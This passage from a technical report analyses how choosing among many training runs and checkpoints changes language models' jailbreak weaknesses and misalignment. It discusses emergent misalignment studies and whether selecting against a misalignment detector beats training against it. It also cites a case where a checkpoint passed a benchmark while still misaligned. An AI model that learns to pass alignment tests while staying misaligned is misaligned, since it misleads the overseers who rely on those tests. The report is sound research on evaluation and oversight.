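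A new pretraining run on the same data changed the model's weak points almost as much as new data did. Even repeating a run with its original seed gave a correlation of only 0.844. For weaknesses to particular jailbreaks, many rounds of safety training on one pretrained model probably provide few independent draws, while each new pretraining run adds nearly one more. If a developer tests one run for jailbreaks and ships another, the test results will only partly apply to the shipped model. The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run.

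Overall failure rates follow a different pattern. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, although the confidence intervals are wide (12% to 70% for the data). As an estimate for its dataset, a single model's average failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. If failure rates had a correlation of 0.3 with a validation score, choosing the best of ten models with that spread by that score would change the expected failure rate by about 1.6 points (own calculation). Chang, Kuo and colleagues did not measure that correlation, so the actual size and direction of the change are unknown.

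Work on emergent misalignment gives more direct evidence of a link between task performance and safety. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security holes, behaves badly in general. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each, and compared their answers to 240 prompts. Insecure code caused significant misalignment with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three others. A result that is significant with only one seed is weak evidence that the seeds really differ. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was 2.06 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 0.99 with the other, and noise may explain why the smaller effect was not significant.

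In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment had already learned 93% of the task on average. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) had 93.3% of the skill at step 8 of 40, and its alignment deteriorated sharply soon afterwards. A developer who chose among that run's checkpoints by skill alone would gain the last few percent of skill but end up with a misaligned model. With the other seed, the same model had fully learned the task by step 8, so she would have had no reason to train it further.

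Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found less room to choose a better-aligned model at a given training loss. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that some would produce safer models. Misalignment mostly rose as training loss fell, and no schedule gave clearly better alignment at an equal or lower loss. Some runs' apparent advantages shrank with larger evaluation samples, which suggests that much of the difference was luck. A developer who selected such runs for low training loss would be selecting almost directly for misalignment. However, low loss on harmful examples is an unusual goal, and neither study shows that ordinary validation scores have a similar link to misalignment.

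### Selecting on an alignment test

A developer can also test for the trait she is worried about and use the result to choose a model. A 2025 Alignment Forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, defends this with a calculation. Suppose a team has many ideas for training an aligned AI, one that reliably does what its developers intend, and 10% of them work. An alignment test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The team trains models using randomly chosen ideas until one passes, and keeps that one. Aligned models that pass and misaligned models that pass each make up 9% of all models, so the model the team keeps has a 50% chance of being aligned.

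If the team instead rewards the model during training for passing, the probability should stay near 10%, according to the post. This estimate assumes that every misaligned model that fails is close, in its weights, to a misaligned model that passes, so training would need to change the weights only slightly to make a detectable problem undetectable. Discarding a model does not change its weights, so it cannot have this effect.

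Since 18% of models pass, the team trains 5.6 models on average and applies log2(1/0.18), or 2.5, bits of selection. This can make no trait more than 5.6 times as likely. Suppose one model in a thousand is misaligned but gives perfect answers on the test. Stopping at the first pass raises the chance of keeping such a model from 0.1% to about 0.6%. If the team instead trained a thousand models and kept the one with the highest test score, the chance would be 63%, provided that no other model scored as high (own calculation). Stopping at a modest bar therefore removes many bad models with few training runs, while searching for the best possible alignment score favours whichever models are best at the test.

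The post acknowledges that real validation differs from its example in both respects, because developers usually want the highest score and use earlier scores to choose what to try next. It argues that much of the process is still trying things at random. This argument weakens as the search becomes more adaptive, because a team that keeps adjusting a failed idea until the result passes is effectively training on the test, slowly and by hand.

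One objection in the post is that the numbers are too optimistic. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, selecting a model that passes raises the probability that it is aligned to 2%. Passing seven such tests would raise it to 56% if their errors were independent (own calculation), but tests written by the same people from similar prompts will tend to miss the same models. Nobody knows the real error rates. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test catches 60% of problems than if it catches 99%.

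A commenter pointed out that the ideas' chances of success might be correlated. The calculation assumes that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working, but alignment might be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. The team will eventually get a pass either way, so trying until one passes leaves the probability of alignment at 10% on average. A model that passes at the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, but one that passes after one failure has a 10% chance, and one that passes after two has a 1.2% chance (own calculation). A team that reports only the model that passed therefore omits important evidence about whether it is aligned. The post's author agreed that selection helps only if some ideas work and others don't, but thought that there would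 be such a mix even if alignment were fairly easy.

Another commenter disputed that selection is better in principle. Training and selection both change the distribution of models, and the comparison depends on how each affects the share of aligned models, the share of misaligned models that pass, and the number of runs the team can afford. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, it would do better than selection, which reaches 50%, even if the test then became useless. The post's answer assumes that misaligned models can easily learn to pass, which is an empirical claim about a particular test. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise says that developers could study ways to prevent misalignment by iterating or training against a detector, and that this is more useful when the detector is more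 robust.

Schreiber and Goldstein's proposed remedy is a real case of such selection. They kept the latest checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment on their 240 prompts, then tested two of the chosen models with adversarial prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted these about as well as the version trained on secure code. Qwen3-235B behaved like its fully trained, misaligned counterpart, so the checkpoint chosen for that model had passed the benchmark while still being misaligned.

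Models that pass the same test can also differ in the kind of misalignment they still have. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. Some models with the same misalignment rate on a standard set of questions had quite different profiles across the eight behaviours. A developer who rejects models on that rate alone may therefore keep models that differ in the behaviour she cares about most.

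The email engineer can use a modest version of this method. She writes test emails with phrases she suspects might mislead a model, and discards every candidate that marks an urgent email as not urgent. If half of all models would pass and she ships the first that does, a flaw tied to some other phrase becomes at most twice as likely. This small increase in risk is worth accepting if the flaws she tested for were common. If she instead picks the most accurate of a thousand candidates that passed, the limit for the other flaw rises to 2,000 times its base rate, or 10.97 bits.

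## A worked estimate for one development programme

The following programme is invented, and the figures derived from it are this report's own calculations. A developer fine-tunes a language model in four rounds. In each round, it tries ten hyperparameter settings with three seeds each and saves twenty checkpoints per run, which gives 30 runs and 600 candidates. The whole programme has 120 runs and 2,400 candidates. The best setting in each round becomes the centre of the next round's ten settings, and the developer ships the highest-scoring candidate from the fourth round.

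### How far the selection could go

The worst-case limit depends on what one round passes to the next.

| What passes between rounds | Number of possible outcomes | Limit, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all candidates come from one fixed distribution | 2,400 | 11.2 |
| The winning setting | 10³ × 600 = 600,000 | 19.2 |
| The winning checkpoint, which the next round trains further | 600⁴, or about 130 billion | 36.9 |

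The first row applies only to a search planned in advance. A developer who counted her candidates and reported log2 2,400 would understate the limit by 8 bits, even if every run started from the same pretrained weights.

The second row applies to that case, in which the developer picks one of ten settings three times and then one of 600 candidates. The figure is valid if the scores influence later rounds only through the choice of centre. If she also used them to decide between a wide and a narrow range of settings after each of the first three rounds, the limit would rise by 3 bits.

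A random model in the second row has gone through one fine-tuning run, but a random model in the third has gone through four rounds of training, so a base probability of one in a million has to refer to a particular row.

### The typical effect of the last round

To estimate the typical effect, we consider only the 600 candidates in the last round and treat their centre as given. We assume a correlation of 0.5 between any two candidates' scores, a score reliability of 0.3, and a correlation of 0.2 between the score and an unmeasured trait.

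The best of 600 independent draws is expected to be 3.09 standard deviations above the average. A correlation of 0.5 between candidates multiplies this lead by √0.5, which reduces it to 2.19. Multiplying 2.19 by √0.3 gives a lead of 1.20 standard deviations in true quality, and multiplying 2.19 by 0.2 gives a shift of 0.44 standard deviations in the trait.

| Property | Average shift, standard deviations | Independent draws with the same shift | The same in bits | KL divergence, bits |
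|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation score | 2.19 | 43 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| True quality | 1.20 | about 5 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Unmeasured trait | 0.44 | about 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.14 |

The last two columns are both in bits, but the second-to-last matches only the average shift. Any comparison between the effect on the score and the effect on the trait should use the same column for both.

If the 600 scores have a standard deviation of one point, the winner scores 3.09 points above their average, and 0.93 points of that lead are real.

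These figures depend on several approximations:

- Scores, true quality and the trait follow a joint normal distribution.
- Every pair of candidates has the same correlation, even two checkpoints from one run.
- The reliability of 0.3 and the trait's correlation of 0.2 describe differences within the pool of 600 candidates. They may be different across everything the procedure could produce.
- True quality and the trait have the same correlation between candidates as the scores do, 0.5. If the trait came mostly from the shared training data and had a correlation of 0.9 between candidates, its average shift would be 0.20 standard deviations instead of 0.44.
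- The developer always takes the highest score and never overrules it on a hunch.
- The choices in the first three rounds have no effect. Including them would increase all the shifts.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time. The reliability range runs from the lowest to the highest value Jordan measured, and the other ranges are guesses. The first three columns of results are KL divergences in bits. The last column is the worst-case limit for the final round alone.

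| Input changed | Score | True quality | Trait | Limit for the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 9.2 |
| 60 candidates instead of 600 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 5.9 |
| 6,000 candidates | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 12.6 |
| Correlation between candidates 0.2 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 0.22 | 9.2 |
| Correlation between candidates 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 9.2 |
| Reliability 0.05 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 9.2 |
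| Reliability 0.86 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.14 | 9.2 |
| Trait's correlation with the score 0.05 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 9.2 |
| Trait's correlation with the score 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 9.2 |

The effect on the unmeasured trait depends most on the trait's correlation with the score. It grows with the square of that correlation, so a tenfold increase in the correlation makes the effect a hundred times larger. The effect on true quality depends most on reliability. The number of candidates matters much less for both, since a hundredfold increase multiplies each effect by only about 2.5.

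In the table, the trait's correlation with the measured score stays at 0.2 as reliability changes. If the trait were instead correlated with true quality, the effect on the trait would range from 0.02 bits at the lowest reliability to 0.4 bits at the highest.

The worst-case limit ignores all three correlations. For the whole programme, the limit depends mainly on whether rounds pass settings or weights to the next round, a choice that changes it by 17.7 bits. Doubling the number of checkpoints adds 1 bit if rounds pass on only settings and 4 bits if they pass on weights.

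### A one-in-a-million defect

Suppose a random model has a dangerous defect with probability one in a million, and only settings pass between rounds. Under the 19.2-bit limit, selection could raise this probability to at most 60%. The trait's 0.14 bits correspond to a factor of 2^0.14, or about 1.1, which would make the probability 1.1 in a million.

This second conversion is a mistake, because the KL divergence is an average over all models. Raising the probability of a defect from one in a million to 1.1% produces a divergence of only 0.14 bits. The typical figure therefore can't rule out even an 11,000-fold increase.

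The probability that the shipped model has the defect depends on how the defect arises. In the first row below, the defect is the extreme end of a smoothly varying trait, such as a tendency that causes harm only when it is very strong. The other rows assume that a defective candidate wins whenever one exists. The last two also assume that the scores always lead the search to the dangerous centre.

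| How the defect arises | Chance that the shipped model has it, per million |
|---|---|
| As the top millionth of a trait with a correlation of 0.2 with the score | about 7 |
| Once per run, equally often at every setting | 30 |
| Afresh at each checkpoint, equally often at every setting | 600 |
| In one run in 1,000, but only around one of the 1,000 possible final centres | 30,000 |
| In one checkpoint in 1,000, but only around one of those centres | 450,000 |
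| Worst-case limit | 600,000 |

The probability rises a thousandfold between the second row and the fourth because the three earlier choices take the search to the one place where the defect is common. The typical figure omits those choices and assumes that the defect has only a weak, smooth relationship with the score, while the limit assumes that the score favours the defect at every step.

If the developer has evidence that the defect depends on the seed alone, she can use 30 in a million. If she knows nothing about how it arises, she can justify only the 60% limit. If the rounds pass on weights, the limit is above 100% and so rules nothing out. To keep the limit below 1% in that case, she would need to know that the defect affects fewer than one random model in 13 trillion, which no amount of testing could establish.

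### How many variants developers try

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete count. It analyses the logs of Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai developed over nine months. The logs list 3,534 training runs, about 30 times as many as the invented programme has, and don't cover the development of the underlying text model.

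Most of those runs could never have become the released model. The runs trained several separate components, and 42% used less than one day of processor time, while only 19 used more than three processor-years. Kyutai's researchers also discarded 1,472 runs as failures because of bugs, bad settings or unsuitable designs. If the procedure produced failures at random 42% of the time, discarding them would amount to 0.78 bits of selection (own calculation).

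*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured computing time instead of counting runs for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Experiments and failed runs used 82.2% of the processor hours, and the final runs used the rest. Experiments and failed runs accounted for 68.5% of the hours in pretraining and 97.1% in direct preference optimization, a later stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

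If every experiment had cost as much as a final run, these shares would imply about two experiments per final run in pretraining and 33 in preference optimization (own calculation). Thirty runs per round is therefore plausible for a late stage of training but far too many for full-scale pretraining. The true number of experiments is probably higher in both stages, since developers usually run smaller experiments. Developers can use a small run's score to choose the large run's settings, even though the small run is not a candidate.

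Commercial developers seem to divide their computing time in a similar way. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of research and development computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Morrison and colleagues give Epoch AI's estimate as 10 to 23%.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes five major rounds of tests on data mixtures for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Each round kept the strong data sources from earlier rounds and added promising new ones. Recipes carried over from round to round, so the limit for settings fits better than the limit for weights. But the released model also went through pretraining, midtraining and several later stages in sequence, each starting from the previous stage's weights, so a full estimate would need to include branching in both settings and weights.

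The number of possible data selections can far exceed the number of runs. For mathematics, the Olmo team compared 25 data sources in 80 short runs and kept five. There are 53,130 ways to choose five sources out of 25, so specifying one choice takes 15.7 bits, compared with 6.3 bits for specifying one of 80 runs (own calculation). Ten settings per round may therefore be too few for a programme that also searches over data.

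In other ways, the invented programme may include too much selection. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the Olmo team trained two midtraining runs with different seeds and averaged their weights instead of picking one. The team also averaged the last three checkpoints of the next stage. If the invented programme averaged the weights from its three seeds in the last round, the limit would fall by 1.6 bits.

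Twenty checkpoints per run is realistic for fine-tuning, although many have little chance of being selected. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained agents to play a text-based household game using 15 data recipes. It saved 16 checkpoints from each run and scored all 240 on 96 games, with eight attempts per game. All 15 selected checkpoints came from between epoch 5 and epoch 8, the last. Only seven of each run's 16 checkpoints fall in that range, so the choice within a run was closer to 2.8 bits (log₂ 7) than 4 (log₂ 16) (own calculation).

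*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about the final choice among finished models. The researchers studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. In the month before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten private variants between January and March 2025. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers saw only a sample of comparisons. The counts also exclude models that the companies had already rejected internally. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor on the same leaderboard.

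Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. The reported uncertainty of about 21 points either way implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high by luck alone (own calculation). Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap probably partly due to a real difference between them. A reliability of 0.3 is believable for such a contest, but two pairs of models are too few to estimate it.

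The other inputs have less support. The correlation of 0.5 between candidates resembles the agreement that van der Wal and colleagues found between seeds, but their result doesn't show how scores would vary together if the company repeated the whole search. The trait's correlation of 0.2 is a guess. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) found that the ranking of learning rates for fine-tuning changed with both model size and the set of tests, which is a reason to doubt that any single value would hold.

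### What an outsider would need

Repeating the calculation requires more than the winner's score and the number of runs. The developer would need to record:

- every run, including failed and discarded ones, with its settings, seed, saved checkpoints and the reason for discarding it;
- every branch point: what options were available, which one she chose, and whether the next run inherited weights, settings or data;
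- the range of settings she could have tried at each point, which defines the base distribution;
- the result of every candidate on every validation item, from which an outsider can estimate the reliability of the scores and how much luck the candidates share;
- every use of the validation items, including who saw which scores and which decisions followed;
- the rule for choosing the winner, including how she broke ties and when she overruled the scores;
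- results on any safety tests for the losing candidates as well as the winner, since the losers are needed to estimate the trait's correlation with the score.

The item-level results for 2,400 candidates and 500 items are 1.2 million ones and zeros, which take up only about 150 kilobytes. With only three seeds per setting, the developer may also want a rough guide to which tests are noisy. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed in their initial weights and ten that differed in the order of their data. Across benchmarks, the spread between the last checkpoints of one run closely tracked the spread from both sources, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. A developer can measure the spread between checkpoints without training more models.

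Existing records usually omit some items on this list. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) collected 682 language-model training runs and found a recorded running time for only 271. Sixteen of its 150 pretraining runs and none of its 150 fine-tuning runs had a named dataset. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) observes that published reports on training show only what worked.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reproduces a paper checklist with a question about whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. Morrison and colleagues suggest that developers report total development cost as a multiple of the final run's cost. Either disclosure would help an outsider judge the size of a search. But a thousand small runs can use as much computing time as one large run, so computing time alone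 doesn't determine the number of branches.

Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to permanently publish the score of every submitted variant, including private ones, and to limit how many a company can test at once. This would provide more of the data needed for the calculation by revealing the scores of the variants the developer didn't choose, though not the earlier choices of seeds, checkpoints and hyperparameters that produced each variant.

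Open projects have shown that outsiders can use detailed records. The Allen Institute for AI released midtraining runs of an earlier model, OLMo 2, with three different seeds. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reconstructed the exact order of the training data for one of these runs, then repeated the run with chosen documents inserted. If a developer also released its discarded runs and their scores, outsiders could check both the limit and the typical figure.
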